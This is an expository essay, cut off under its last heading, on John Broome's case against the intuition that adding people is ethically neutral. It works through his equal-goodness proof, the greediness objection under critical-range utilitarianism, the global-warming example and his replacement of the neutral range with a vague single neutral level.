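# John Broome's argument against the intuition of neutrality about adding people

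## What does the intuition of neutrality say, and why can it not mean equal goodness?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Many people come to it thinking that adding a person to the world, with a life somewhere between bad and excellent, makes the world neither better nor worse. The Oxford philosopher John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. He finds it attractive himself, but in *Weighing lives*, Broome (2004) concluded that no coherent theory of value can include it.

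Broome argues that the intuition of neutrality leads to a contradiction if "neither better nor worse" means "equally good". If it means instead that the two outcomes are incommensurate (neither is better, and they are not equally good), the contradiction goes away, but adding people can then cancel losses and gains to others, a defect he calls greediness.

### The intuition and its limits

The best-known statement of the intuition comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, uses road safety to show how deeply held this attitude is. When a government makes the roads safer, some people who would have died young survive. Many of them go on to have children who would otherwise never have existed, and those children have children in turn. Populations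 do not seem to return to their old size after such a change, so there are extra people in every later generation, and their combined wellbeing will generally be much greater than that of the people who were saved. Yet economists who put a value on road safety count the survivors and leave out the descendants. The only exception Broome knew of was a theoretical article from 1981, which was not a guide to valuation.

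Broome infers that scarcity cannot explain why we treat new people differently from people whose lives are saved. We treat a new person's wellbeing as not counting. Each new person uses resources and leaves less for the rest of us, but so does a survivor, every year, and nobody regards that as a reason to let people die on the roads.

The same attitude appears in private life. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, describes a couple who would neither gain nor lose by having a child. The child would almost certainly have a good life and harm nobody, but the couple decide not to have one for some unimportant reason. Few of us think they do wrong. If a genetic defect meant that any child of theirs would live briefly and in constant pain, we would think it wrong of them to have one. So the intuition has a lower limit. It may also have an upper limit, since some people think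 it is good to add a person whose life would be superb, though others think neutrality has no upper limit.

Narveson also gave arguments for the intuition, two of which are recounted in Broome's half of an exchange, *The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton 1994). The first is that one outcome is surely better than another only if it is better for someone, and existing is not better for a person than never existing. The second is that we owe our moral duties to particular people, and we cannot owe anyone a duty to create her, because if we failed to create her there would be nobody we had failed.

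In the 2022 handbook chapter *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome points out that many people who feel neutral about extra lives still think human extinction would be very bad, even though extinction is just an extreme fall in population. These views could be consistent if extinction is bad for some reason unconnected with the lives that would be missing. But the apparent conflict is a reason to examine the intuition of neutrality before relying on it.

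### The terms of the argument

Broome's claim concerns the goodness of outcomes, not duties. He takes neutrality to mean that a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than an otherwise identical world without her. "Neutral" could also have a normative meaning, that it is false both that one ought to have a child and that one ought not to. Broome sets this reading aside and leaves open whether it survives. If people's intuition is really about duty, his argument does not apply to it.

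A person's *lifetime wellbeing* is a number representing how good her whole life is for her. Broome does not say what makes a life good, but he assumes that differences in wellbeing can be compared, both within one life and between people. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, gives the example of four lives at 10, 6, 5 and 3. The gap between the first two is twice the gap between the last two, but we cannot conclude that the first life is twice as good as the third, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

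A *distribution* lists everyone who ever lives, with each person's lifetime wellbeing. The list is timeless, so it includes Julius Caesar and people not yet born. Killing someone therefore does not take her off the list, though it usually lowers her lifetime wellbeing. The *betterness ordering* ranks distributions by "better than". It is complete if, for every pair of distributions, one is better than the other or the two are equally good. Otherwise it is incomplete.

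*Mere addition*, a phrase from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), means adding a person without changing anyone else's wellbeing. The *neutral range* is the set of wellbeing levels at which mere addition makes the world neither better nor worse. The intuition of neutrality holds that this range contains many levels. A *neutral level* is a single level at which mere addition leaves the world exactly as good as before.

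Broome's first attempt to state the intuition exactly was the *constituency principle*, which did not mention a range. He discussed it in the 1994 exchange and again in 1996. It applies to two outcomes that contain the same people, except that one also contains an extra person with a good life. One outcome is at least as good as the other exactly when it is at least as good for the people who exist in both, who form the constituency. The principle seems to capture Narveson's slogan, but it fails because it implies that adding a person with a good life, when nobody else gains or loses, leaves the world equally good.

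### The proof against equal goodness

The proof needs only three distributions. Adam and Eve exist in all of them, and Cain exists in two. Suppose that 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range.

| Distribution | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B+ | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose also that a neutral addition leaves the world equally good. Adding Cain to A at 1 gives B, and adding him at 3 gives B+, so B and B+ are each exactly as good as A. Equal goodness is transitive, so B and B+ are equally good.

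But B and B+ contain the same three people, and B+ is better for Cain and equally good for Adam and Eve. Broome applies the *principle of personal good*: if two distributions contain the same people, and one is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, then it is better. So B+ is better than B, which contradicts the previous result.

Any two different levels produce the same contradiction, so if neutrality means equal goodness, there can be at most one neutral level.

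Cullity (2005), in a review with the same title as Broome's book *Weighing Lives*, sets out the proof with three people at wellbeing level 10 and a fourth who lives at 10, lives at 1 or does not live. Cullity draws the last step from Broome's interpersonal addition theorem, on which the better of two distributions for the same people is the one with the larger weighted total of wellbeing. The proof needs only the weaker principle of personal good, which doesn't involve adding up wellbeing or trading one person's gain against another's loss, so a critic of utilitarian arithmetic cannot reject the proof on that ground.

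Having at most one neutral level is compatible with having none. To show that a neutral level exists, Broome added the assumption that the betterness ordering is complete. It is hard to believe that A is better than every distribution that adds Cain, however good his life, or worse than every one, however dreadful his life. Broome argued that there must be a level between these extremes at which A and the distribution with Cain are equally good. (Strictly, this also requires that the ordering not jump from "worse" to "better" without passing through equality.) The level may vary with the circumstances. Average utilitarianism, which ranks distributions by average wellbeing, puts it at the average of the people already there, which for A is 3.5. Adding Cain at 3 then makes the world worse, and adding him at 5 makes it better, although Adam and Eve gain nothing from his arrival. Broome suspects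 that economists like the average because they care about making people well off and have no wish for more of them. If so, the average does not fit their view, because it counts adding anyone above the current average as an improvement.

### What it would cost to reject a premise

The proof assumes that neutrality means equal goodness. It also assumes that the neutral range has more than one level, that the principle of personal good holds, that equal goodness is transitive, and that the same betterness ordering applies to all three comparisons.

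Shrinking the neutral range to a single level of wellbeing removes the contradiction, but it also removes most of the intuition. The intuition is that adding people is generally neutral, whereas a single neutral level would make nearly every addition either good or bad.

Giving up the principle of personal good looks worse. It would mean accepting that B+ is no better than B, so if Cain exists either way, the world is no better when his life goes well than when it goes barely well. Nobody drawn to neutrality thinks this. They think the couple may choose whether to have a child, but that if they have one, they should make its life go as well as possible.

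In 1994 Broome tried to capture that pair of thoughts with a conditional good, an idea he adapted from Bernard Williams. On this proposal, Cain's wellbeing is good on condition that he exists. It makes B+ better than B, but it counts neither for nor against his existing, so B and B+ are both equally as good as A. Broome found the idea attractive but judged it incoherent, because calling the good "conditional" does not change this ranking. Ordinary conditional wants work differently. If someone who wants a smooth sea only when she crosses the Channel is indifferent between staying at home and a rough crossing, she must prefer a smooth crossing to staying at home.

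With A, B and B+, the conditional view at least gives the sensible advice to choose A or B+ and never B. But it fails for parents who already have one child. They can keep one child at 5, have a second with the two at 6 and 1, or have a second with both at 4. Two children at 6 and 1 are better than one at 5, because the first child gains and the second child's existence does not count. Two children at 4 are better than two at 6 and 1, because the total is larger and more equally shared. But one child at 5 is better than two at 4, because the first child does better alone. Every option is worse than some other, so the view gives the parents no basis for choosing.

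The philosopher Larry Temkin has long argued that betterness might run in a circle like this. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, contrasts an Internal Aspects View of the goodness of outcomes with an Essentially Comparative View, on which the considerations that matter can change with the pair being compared. The Essentially Comparative View fits the running example quite well, since Cain's wellbeing matters when we compare B with B+ but not when we compare either with A.

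Broome replies that "better than" is the comparative of "good", and that the comparative of any property must be transitive. If one outcome has at least as much goodness as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, the first has at least as much as the third. "To the left of" is not transitive for people sitting at a round table, but it is not the comparative of a property, because people don't have amounts of leftness. On Broome's view, someone whose considered judgements stay intransitive must be judging something other than betterness.

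Broome also has an example that Temkin's explanation does not cover. Cain starts with a wellbeing of 1 and Abel with 3. If Abel is removed and Cain rises to 2, the world improves, by the constituency principle. If Cain then rises to 3 and Seth is added at 1, the world improves again. Both comparisons depend on Cain's wellbeing, so a change of criterion cannot excuse a failure of transitivity. Yet the first and last worlds each have one person at 3 and one at 1. They differ only in who those people are, and they are surely equally good.

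This example defeats the constituency principle but doesn't settle the dispute with Temkin, who can reject both the idea that each outcome has a fixed amount of goodness and Broome's argument from comparatives, which depends on it. Giving up transitivity has a serious drawback, though, because Broome is asking whether neutrality has a place in a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, and without transitivity there is no such ranking.

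### Betterness relative to a population

The remaining premise is that a single betterness ordering applies to all the comparisons. The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed instead that each population has its own ordering. Relative to a given population, the value of a distribution is a weighted sum of wellbeing, where members of that population have a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight *t* between 0 and 1. Dasgupta did not accept the intuition of neutrality, but Broome saw that the theory might accommodate it.

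Relative to Adam and Eve, A has a value of 7, B of 7 + *t*, and B+ of 7 + 3*t*. If *t* is zero, all three are equally good. Relative to Adam, Eve and Cain, the values are 7, 8 and 10, so B+ is better than B. Each ordering is transitive, and the contradiction disappears because "equally good" and "better" now belong to different orderings.

Dasgupta turned these orderings into advice with a two-stage procedure. The first stage groups the options by who exists in them and picks the best option in each group by that population's ordering. In the second stage, the people making the choice compare the winners by their own ordering. Here B+ eliminates B at the first stage. Adam and Eve then compare A with B+ and find a tie if *t* is zero, as the intuition recommends. For the parents with one child, two children at 4 each eliminate two children at 6 and 1. One child at 5 then wins if *t* is below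 a quarter, since 5 exceeds 4 + 4*t*.

Broome rejected the proposal in 1994, in 1996, and again in *Weighing Lives*, each time because he found no convincing rationale for it. Dasgupta's rationale was that members of a community, such as a family, have special claims on one another. That might justify giving outsiders less weight, but the intuition requires giving them no weight, and Broome finds it implausible that any community may ignore outsiders entirely. The rationale also misdescribes the intuition, which was that a possible child has no interest in being created, not that she is an outsider whose interest should be discounted.

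The procedure's verdict also depends on people's identities, which seems arbitrary. Suppose the second child in the 6-and-1 option would be a different child from the second child in the 4-and-4 option. The two options then have different populations, so 6 and 1 passes the first stage and, with *t* below a quarter, wins the second. The verdict has changed merely because the child would be someone else. One could instead group the options by the number of people, but Broome objects that a number is not a community, so the rationale from special claims would no longer apply.

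His last objection is about whether relative betterness can guide choices. Suppose the parents could decide before conceiving a second child whether their two children would be at 6 and 1 or at 4 and 4. Surely they ought to choose 4 and 4. Yet if *t* is low enough, 6 and 1 is better relative to the three people who exist when they choose. If the parents ought not to follow the ordering that is supposedly theirs, it is hard to see what it means. This seems to me his most damaging point, because no adjustment of the weights answers it while keeping outsiders at zero.

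### Incommensurate outcomes

One might still reject the step from "neither better nor worse" to "equally good". The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying in France with his mother, who desperately needed him, and escaping to Britain to fight with the Free French. The two courses serve such different values that, plausibly, neither is better and yet they are not equally good. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But if a neighbour promised to help with the mother's care, staying would be better than it was before, and it still need not be better than leaving.

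The defender of neutrality can describe Cain's case in the same way. A is incommensurate with both B and B+, and B+ is better than B. Unlike equal goodness, being neither better nor worse is not transitive, so nothing follows about B and B+ that conflicts with the principle of personal good. The betterness ordering is incomplete on this reading, but it can still be transitive, because transitivity constrains an ordering only where one ranked pair links to another, and only one pair here is ranked. Adam Morton, who like other writers uses the word "incomparable", made the general point in his half of the 1994 exchange that treating the creation of people as indifferent raises no formal problem for anyone who accepts that some outcomes are incomparable in value.

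It is less clear whether Cain's case resembles the student's. Rabinowicz reports Broome's complaint that a mere addition involves only more or less of one kind of value, with no clash between different kinds, so anyone who defends this reading must explain why the outcomes should be incommensurate. That demand is fair, but leaving a gap in an ordering unexplained does not make the ordering contradictory. The proof against equal goodness does not refute this reading, and Broome's most serious objection to it is greediness.

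## How does adding people cancel out losses and gains to others?

If neutral additions produce incommensurate outcomes, Cain can join Adam and Eve at any level in the neutral range without contradiction. A problem arises when someone else gains or loses at the same time. Rabinowicz presents Broome's case with four distributions, two of which, A and B, appeared earlier. Levels 1 and 3 are again in the neutral range.

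| Distribution | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

### The argument from four distributions

B merely adds Cain to A, so A and B are incommensurate. C has the same three people as B, but Cain has 2 more, Eve has 1 less, and all three are equally well off, so C is better than B.

It follows that A is not better than C. If it were, it would also be better than B, because C is better than B and betterness is transitive. A and C cannot be equally good either, because anything exactly as good as C is better than B, and A is not.

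Comparing A and C with D shows that C is not better than A either. By the principle of personal good, A is better than D, since Eve has more in A and Adam has the same in both. C only adds Cain to D, so C and D are incommensurate. If C were better than A, it would also be better than D, but it is not. So A and C are incommensurate.

It is hard to accept that C is not worse than A. In moving from A to C, Eve loses 1 and Cain is added at a neutral level. Her loss is bad and his addition is supposedly neither good nor bad, so the combination should be bad. Instead, Cain's addition cancels Eve's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can "swallow up" bad things.

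The claim that C is better than B is the only step that requires weighing one person's interests against another's. Broome asks readers to accept only that some such change is an improvement, which does not require utilitarianism. He chose a change that egalitarians should like, because the worst-off person gains. If Eve's loss seems too large, the example can use a smaller one. To block the argument altogether, someone would have to hold that no gain to Cain within the neutral range could outweigh any loss to Eve, however slight, even though Cain exists in both distributions.

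Broome acknowledges that his example is a version of the mere addition paradox, which Derek Parfit first published in 1982. Parfit starts with a large population whose lives are well worth living. He adds extra people with worse lives that are still worth living, then makes everyone equally well off. The final population is twice as large as the original, but everyone in it is worse off than the original people were. The addition seems not to make things worse, and the levelling seems to make them better. If both judgements are right, Parfit (1996) explains, the final outcome cannot be worse than the starting point.

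Parfit wrote that we seem forced to conclude that the larger population would be better. Broome concludes only that it would not be worse, which is all that follows if the betterness ordering may be incomplete. This weaker conclusion is enough for his purpose, because if the addition were neutral in the intuitive sense, Eve's loss should still have made the world worse.

### Cancelled gains, and subtraction

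Additions can cancel gains in the same way. Rabinowicz's example again uses the neutral levels 1 and 3.

| Distribution | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | 3 | 1 | does not exist |
| B′ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C′ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D′ | 3 | 2 | does not exist |

In moving from A′ to C′, Eve gains 1 unit of wellbeing and Cain is added with a wellbeing of 1. Under the intuition of neutrality, merely adding Cain makes the world neither better nor worse. B′ is better than C′, because Cain has 2 more there and Eve only 1 less. If C′ were better than A′, or exactly as good, B′ would therefore be better than A′, which is ruled out because B′ merely adds Cain to A′. D′ is better than A′, so if A′ were better than C′, D′ would be better than C′ too. That is also ruled out, because C′ merely adds Cain to D′. A′ and C′ are therefore incommensurate, so Eve's gain does not make the world better when Cain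 is also added.

Broome points out that the cases also work in reverse. In the move from C to A, Eve gains and Cain never exists. A benefit plus a neutral subtraction should be an improvement, but this move isn't one. In the move from C′ to A′, the subtraction cancels a loss.

One might hope to avoid greediness by insisting that a loss combined with neutral changes always makes the world worse. An example from Cullity's review shows why this fails. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 10, and consider three distributions with two people in each:

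| Distribution | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 1 | does not exist |
| G | 1 | does not exist | 10 |
| H | does not exist | 10 | 1 |

Only Adam exists in both F and G, and he does better in F. Eve's absence from G and Cain's presence there are neutral, so F should be better than G. By the same reasoning, G is better than H because it is better for Cain, and H is better than F because it is better for Eve, which makes the ranking circular.

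This example, like the proof against equal goodness, does not depend on utilitarian arithmetic, so it supports Broome's case more strongly than the argument from four distributions does. If betterness is transitive and adding people is neutral at both 1 and 10, then neutral changes must sometimes cancel a loss or a gain.

### How much can an addition cancel?

The examples so far show that greediness exists, but not how large its effects are. For that we need a theory that ranks distributions of different sizes. The usual choice is *critical-range utilitarianism*, which Rabinowicz calls neutral-range utilitarianism. Take any level *v* in the neutral range, subtract it from each person's lifetime wellbeing, and add up the results:

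value of a distribution at *v* = the sum of (wellbeing − *v*) over everyone who exists in it

One distribution is better than another if its value is higher at every *v* in the range. Two distributions are equally good if their values are the same at every *v*. Otherwise, they are incommensurate.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, trace the theory to Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, who in 1984 proposed subtracting a single fixed level. Broome objected in 1992 that such a level is difficult to identify and justify, and they replied with a version that uses an interval instead.

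If two distributions contain the same number of people, *v* cancels out and the one with the larger total is better. Incommensurateness therefore arises only between populations of different sizes. In the example, A has a value of 7 − 2*v* and C a value of 9 − 3*v*. C has the higher value when *v* is below 2, and A does when *v* is above 2, so neither is better if *v* ranges from 1 to 3.

In general, suppose the range runs from *l* to *u*, and *n* people are added at a level *w* between those limits, while the people already there lose a total of *L*. The value at *v* then changes by *n*(*w* − *v*) − *L*. This change is always negative at *v* = *u* and is highest at *v* = *l*, where it equals *n*(*w* − *l*) − *L*. If *L* is smaller than *n*(*w* − *l*), the change is positive at *l* and negative at *u*, so the two distributions are incommensurate. If *L* is larger, the change is negative throughout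 the range, so the world is worse.

If others gain a total of *G*, the change is *n*(*w* − *v*) + *G*. This is positive at *v* = *l*, and negative at *v* = *u* if *G* is smaller than *n*(*u* − *w*). So the added people cancel any total loss smaller than *n*(*w* − *l*) and any total gain smaller than *n*(*u* − *w*).

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people arrive at level 2, and the range runs from 1 to 3. Both limits are then 1,000.

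| Existing people's total | Change in value at *v* = 1 | Change in value at *v* = 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls by 900 | +100 | −1,900 | incommensurate |
| falls by 1,100 | −100 | −2,100 | worse |
| rises by 900 | +1,900 | −100 | incommensurate |
| rises by 1,100 | +2,100 | +100 | better |

A fall of 900 could mean that ninety people each drop from 12 to 2. On this theory, their loss does not make the world worse, provided the thousand newcomers are added.

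Moving the newcomers up or down within the range changes how much loss and how much gain they can cancel, but the two limits always add up to *n*(*u* − *l*), which is 2,000 here. A narrower range is less greedy, though adding more people can make up for this. Cullity observes that any range, however narrow, produces counterintuitive cases. In one of his cases, the range runs from 0 to 10, and a world with four people at 10, 10, 5 and 5 is not better than a world with three people at 10, 10 and 1. Yet the larger population has a higher total and a higher average, and nobody who exists in both worlds is worse off in the larger one.

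The limits grow with *n*, so no finite loss is too large to cancel. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, calls the worst consequences maximal greediness. Suppose blank lives, which contain nothing good and nothing bad, fall within the range. Then however good one population is and however bad another is, adding enough blank lives to the good one makes it no longer better than the bad one.

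Raising the range so that blank lives fall below it does not help, because the range will then include some lives that contain happiness and no suffering. Adding enough of those lives to the good population has the same effect.

These large-scale results need more support than Cain's case does. Rabinowicz imagines Adam and Eve falling from 30 and 40 to 3 each, while a hundred people join them at 3. With *v* ranging from 1 to 3, the formula makes the two outcomes incommensurate, because the larger population has more value than the original pair at *v* = 1 (204 against 68) but less at *v* = 3 (0 against 64).

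Without the formula, we would reach the same result by first adding the hundred people at 1 and then claiming that raising each of them by 2 outweighs losses of 27 and 37 to Adam and Eve. Rabinowicz grants that not everyone will accept this. Someone who denies that many small gains can outweigh a few very large losses can still accept that C is better than B. That person would accept that greediness exists, but how far it extends would remain open.

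### The ends of the range

The rule above says "smaller than" because cases exactly at the limits depend on how one defines the theory. Bossert and colleagues show that earlier writers treated two different definitions as equivalent. When critical-range utilitarianism compares populations of different sizes, it requires the better distribution to have a higher value at every *v*. Their term "critical-band utilitarianism" refers to a theory that requires only that the better distribution's value be at least as high at every *v*.

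Suppose the range includes both its endpoints, 1 and 3, and one person is added at exactly 3. The value rises by 3 − *v*, which is positive for every *v* in the range except 3, where it is zero. On the critical-range definition, this one tie makes the two outcomes incommensurate. On the critical-band definition, adding a person at 3 makes the world better, and adding one at exactly 1 makes it worse. Thornley, who uses the "at least as good" definition, finds it strange that a level inside the range is not neutral, but thinks this matters little.

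It does affect the argument from four distributions, because Cain lives at exactly 1 or 3. If the critical band ends at those levels, B is worse than A and C is better than D, so two of the premises fail. But A and C are still incommensurate, because their values cross at 2, well inside the band. The two definitions agree if the range excludes its end points, which Bossert and colleagues prefer because they think levels very close to a neutral level should also be neutral.

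### Global warming

Broome's main example of greediness in practice is global warming. It will kill people through floods, storms, drought, heat and the spread of tropical diseases. In 2005 he expected hundreds of thousands of extra deaths a year. In the 2022 chapter, he uses estimates by Tamma Carleton and colleagues, which imply about 7 million deaths a year in 2100 under a pessimistic scenario and about 1.5 million if the world makes moderately strenuous efforts to limit warming.

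Warming will also change how many people ever live. Young people killed by it will leave fewer descendants, and others will have to migrate. Ten million people in Bangladesh live within a metre of sea level, and migration on that scale affects how many children people have. Broome predicts that the change in population, like the one from safer roads, will persist and probably grow large, but he does not predict whether it will be a rise or a fall.

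Broome's argument works the same way whether people are added or never come into existence. If *n* people at level *w* never come into existence, the value at *v* changes by −*n*(*w* − *v*) and the value at *u* by *n*(*u* − *w*), so their absence cancels any total loss to others smaller than *n*(*u* − *w*). The more two distributions differ in population, the more likely they are to be incommensurate. Broome concludes that, if there is a neutral range, global warming is "probably not bad, but neutral", despite the people it kills. He thinks this is absurd and that it defeats the intuition of neutrality as a view about goodness.

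This conclusion is only probable. Broome says the outcome depends on how many people die and how much they lose, how many lives warming adds or prevents and how good those lives are, and how wide the neutral range is. It also depends on whether the harm keeps growing along with the difference in population. In 2005 he could see no end to the killing. But in *Utilitarianism and Climate Change*, he argues that people adapt to whatever temperature prevails, so once warming stops, the higher temperature will eventually stop killing them. That would limit the deaths while the difference in population kept accumulating, which makes cancellation more likely.

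Rabinowicz, drawing on Broome, points out that warming will both add people and prevent many others from existing who otherwise would have. Showing that the combined result is incommensurate takes a further argument. Critical-range utilitarianism supplies one, since it evaluates outcomes only by the total wellbeing and the number of people, whoever they are. A defender of neutrality who rejects that theory could ask for a different argument.

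One of Broome's two complaints here is about what "neutral" means. The intuition was attractive because adding a person seemed not to have what *Weighing Lives* calls "a value that counts against other values". An addition that can cancel Eve's loss does count against other values, so Broome denies that it is neutral in the sense people had in mind.

Broome's other complaint, which he considers much more serious, is that greedy neutrality does not let us ignore effects on population, as we need it to. We normally judge warming by the harm it does and leave out its effects on population, and the intuition seemed to justify this. But if those effects can cancel the harm, we cannot leave them out, even if each added life is neutral on its own. Broome says the same of taxes. Working out the costs and benefits of a tax change would be pointless, because the change would also alter the population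 and would probably come out neutral.

The complaint about practice does not depend on the one about meaning. Even if "neutral" only ever meant "neither better nor worse", as a defender might reply, a greedy neutral range would not justify ignoring population. Economists who estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, currently count deaths but implicitly assume that climate change has no effect on births. In his essay on utilitarianism, Broome calls that assumption implausible, since even a carbon tax would change how much people travel, whom they meet and whom they have children with.

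## What does Broome put in place of the neutral range, and does it do better?

Broome replaces the neutral range with a single neutral level. Adding a person makes the world better if their wellbeing is above that level and worse if it is below. The value of a distribution is the sum of (wellbeing − *ν*) over everyone who exists in it, where *ν* is the neutral level. Broome calls this formula the standardized total principle. Critical-range utilitarianism repeats the calculation at every level in its range, whereas Broome does it only at one. *The Standardized Total Principle* (2004), the chapter of *Weighing Lives* that derives the formula, presents it as total utilitarianism, understood in the only way that makes good sense. The zero point of the wellbeing scale is arbitrary, so we can set it at the neutral level, and the formula then adds up wellbeing. People can still disagree about what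 kind of life is at the neutral level.

### One level, vaguely located

In a later handbook chapter, *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome gives a short argument for the formula. He assumes that it does not matter which people exist, and that each person's wellbeing contributes separately to the value of the world. To compare populations of different sizes, we also need to know the level of wellbeing at which an extra person adds nothing to that value. The proof against equal goodness shows that there is at most one such level.

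That level might still vary with the circumstances, as it does on average utilitarianism. Broome rejects average utilitarianism because the average covers everyone who ever lives, so the value of adding a person this century would depend on how well people lived in the Stone Age. He takes the neutral level to be constant. If a person's contribution also rises in step with her wellbeing, the result is the formula above.

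But Broome thinks the neutral level is vague. He treats vagueness by *supervaluation*, which considers every *sharpening*, or acceptable way of making a vague term precise. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. Suppose the candidates for the neutral level run from 1 to 3. C, in which Adam, Eve and Cain all live at 3, is better than A if the level is below 2 and worse if it is above 2, so it is indeterminate which is better.

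A defender of the neutral range can do the same sums but concludes that A is definitely neither better than C, nor worse, nor equally good. On Broome's view, it is definite that one of these three relations holds, but indeterminate which.

### The collapsing principle

Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for a neutral range. Suppose there is such a range, and 3 is definitely in it. The upper edge of the range is presumably vague, so suppose 6 is a borderline case. If Cain joins Adam and Eve at 6, it is indeterminate whether the resulting world is better than A.

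But A is definitely not better than the world with Cain at 6. The principle of personal good implies that the world with Cain at 6 is better than the world with Cain at 3 on every sharpening. So if A were better than the world with Cain at 6 on some sharpening, it would also be better than the world with Cain at 3 on that sharpening. That cannot be so, because 3 is definitely in the neutral range.

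Broome's *collapsing principle* is incompatible with this combination. Applied to betterness, the principle is that if X is definitely not better than Y, and it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The rationale is that Y has a higher standing in the comparison, which ought to be enough to make it better. The principle implies that adding Cain at 6 definitely makes the world better, which we supposed was indeterminate. Broome concluded that if the edge is vague, no level is definitely in the neutral range. Rabinowicz notes that this still leaves room for indeterminate incommensurateness, where it is never definite that an addition is neutral.

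The philosopher Erik Carlson challenged the principle in 2004 with a comparison of two philosophers. One has rhetorical skill and the other has none, but they are equally good in every other respect. It is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill matters to being a good philosopher, but if it does, it counts in a philosopher's favour. So it is indeterminate whether the skilled speaker is the better philosopher, but the other is definitely not better. Carlson's paper reached Broome as his book was going to press, and he added a footnote acknowledging its force.

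Rabinowicz thinks mere addition has the same structure as Carlson's case, because adding Cain with a life at level 6 definitely does not make the world worse but may or may not make it better. The parallel is close but not exact. If rhetorical skill does not matter, Carlson's two philosophers are *equally good*, whereas if 6 is in the neutral range, the worlds with and without Cain are incommensurate. Carlson's case undermines Broome's principle without providing an example of definite incommensurateness.

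### Broome's later defence

Broome returned to the question in "Incommensurateness Is Vagueness", his chapter of the 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, edited by Andersson and Herlitz. By then Luke Elson had persuaded him that the collapsing principle is not always true. In Elson's example, he prefers any large country to any that is not large as a holiday destination, but size makes no further difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. The collapsing principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large, and that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large.

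This example doesn't refute a weaker principle, which implies only that Y is definitely better than X or equally good. That principle would still rule out a neutral range with a vague edge, but Broome doesn't rely on it because he sees no reason to accept it once the original has failed. He still thinks the collapsing principle may hold in common cases, and he adds two other considerations.

One argument for vagueness is that as we improve one of two options, it should seem to compare steadily better with the other. Vagueness can explain this gradation, because the improved option is better on more and more sharpenings. But if there is a zone in which definitely neither option is better, improvements within it seem to make no difference to the comparison. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, since something other than vagueness might explain the gradation.

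His main argument is a puzzle about Sartre's student. On Monday the student can stay with his mother or travel to Britain by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By Tuesday the safe route has closed. He can stay or take a more dangerous route, and he leaves. He ends up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one. Assuming that one may choose any option when the alternative is not better, both choices were permissible if staying is definitely incommensurate with both journeys. If the incommensurateness is only vagueness, on every sharpening either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. So it is definite that at least one of his choices was wrong, although it may be indeterminate which.

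The same puzzle arises with Cain. Suppose Adam and Eve turn down a chance to have him at wellbeing level 3 and later accept a chance to have him at level 1. Neither choice affects their own wellbeing. At every candidate neutral level from 1 to 3, at least one of these decisions makes the world worse than it could have been, whereas neither does if those levels form a neutral range.

This is an advantage for vagueness, but it isn't a proof. Broome himself once held that the student does nothing wrong, and that only the tendency of intentions to persist protects him from the bad outcome. Someone who still thinks so has no reason to give up definite incommensurateness. In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome allows that a neutral range may exist, and suggests that our difficulty in identifying a single neutral level is a reason to think one does. His case against the range therefore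 depends mostly on greediness.

### Does indeterminacy spread in the same way?

In the earlier case, Adam and Eve fall from 30 and 40 to 3 each while a hundred people join them at 3. This change makes the world better if the neutral level is below 2.36 and worse if it is above. So if the candidate neutral levels run from 1 to 3, it is indeterminate whether the change makes the world worse.

Broome grants that indeterminacy spreads just as incommensurateness does, but he doesn't offer vagueness as an interpretation of neutrality. A defender of the neutral range calls the hundred additions neutral and then has to explain how they cancel a terrible loss. Broome holds that each addition is good, bad or exactly neutral, and that it is indeterminate which. On his view the additions are possibly good, so it isn't odd that they can make up for something bad.

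That resolves the complaint about the meaning of "neutral". It also partly answers the complaint about practice, because Broome no longer claims that we may ignore population. But he also rejected the neutral range because he found it incredible that global warming might not be bad. On his own theory it may be indeterminate whether global warming is bad, and Rabinowicz reasonably asks whether that is any more credible. Broome also concedes that when it is vague which option is better, knowing how to choose is "just as difficult" as when the options are incommensurate.

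Making the neutral level precise would remove the indeterminacy, but added people could then outweigh losses instead of just cancelling them. In *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, Vallentyne compares a world where three people each have wellbeing 5 with one where only two of them exist, each at 6. If the neutral level is 1, the three-person world is better, with a total of 12 above that level against 10, even though the two people who exist in both worlds are worse off in it. Vallentyne thinks their interests should have priority over adding a third person.

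Broome accepts that his theory has radical consequences. In the 2005 essay, he describes giving up the intuition as going "out of the frying pan into the fire". We can no longer assume that global warming is bad just because it will kill millions, since its effects on population might be good enough to outweigh the deaths. Discounting future wellbeing would make those effects less important, but Broome rejects it. At a constant discount rate large enough to help, the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars would be far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. Discounting only from the present onwards avoids this, but then how good the same events are depends on when they are evaluated. It could be right for someone to do something that she should later undo, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

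### Where should the level be?

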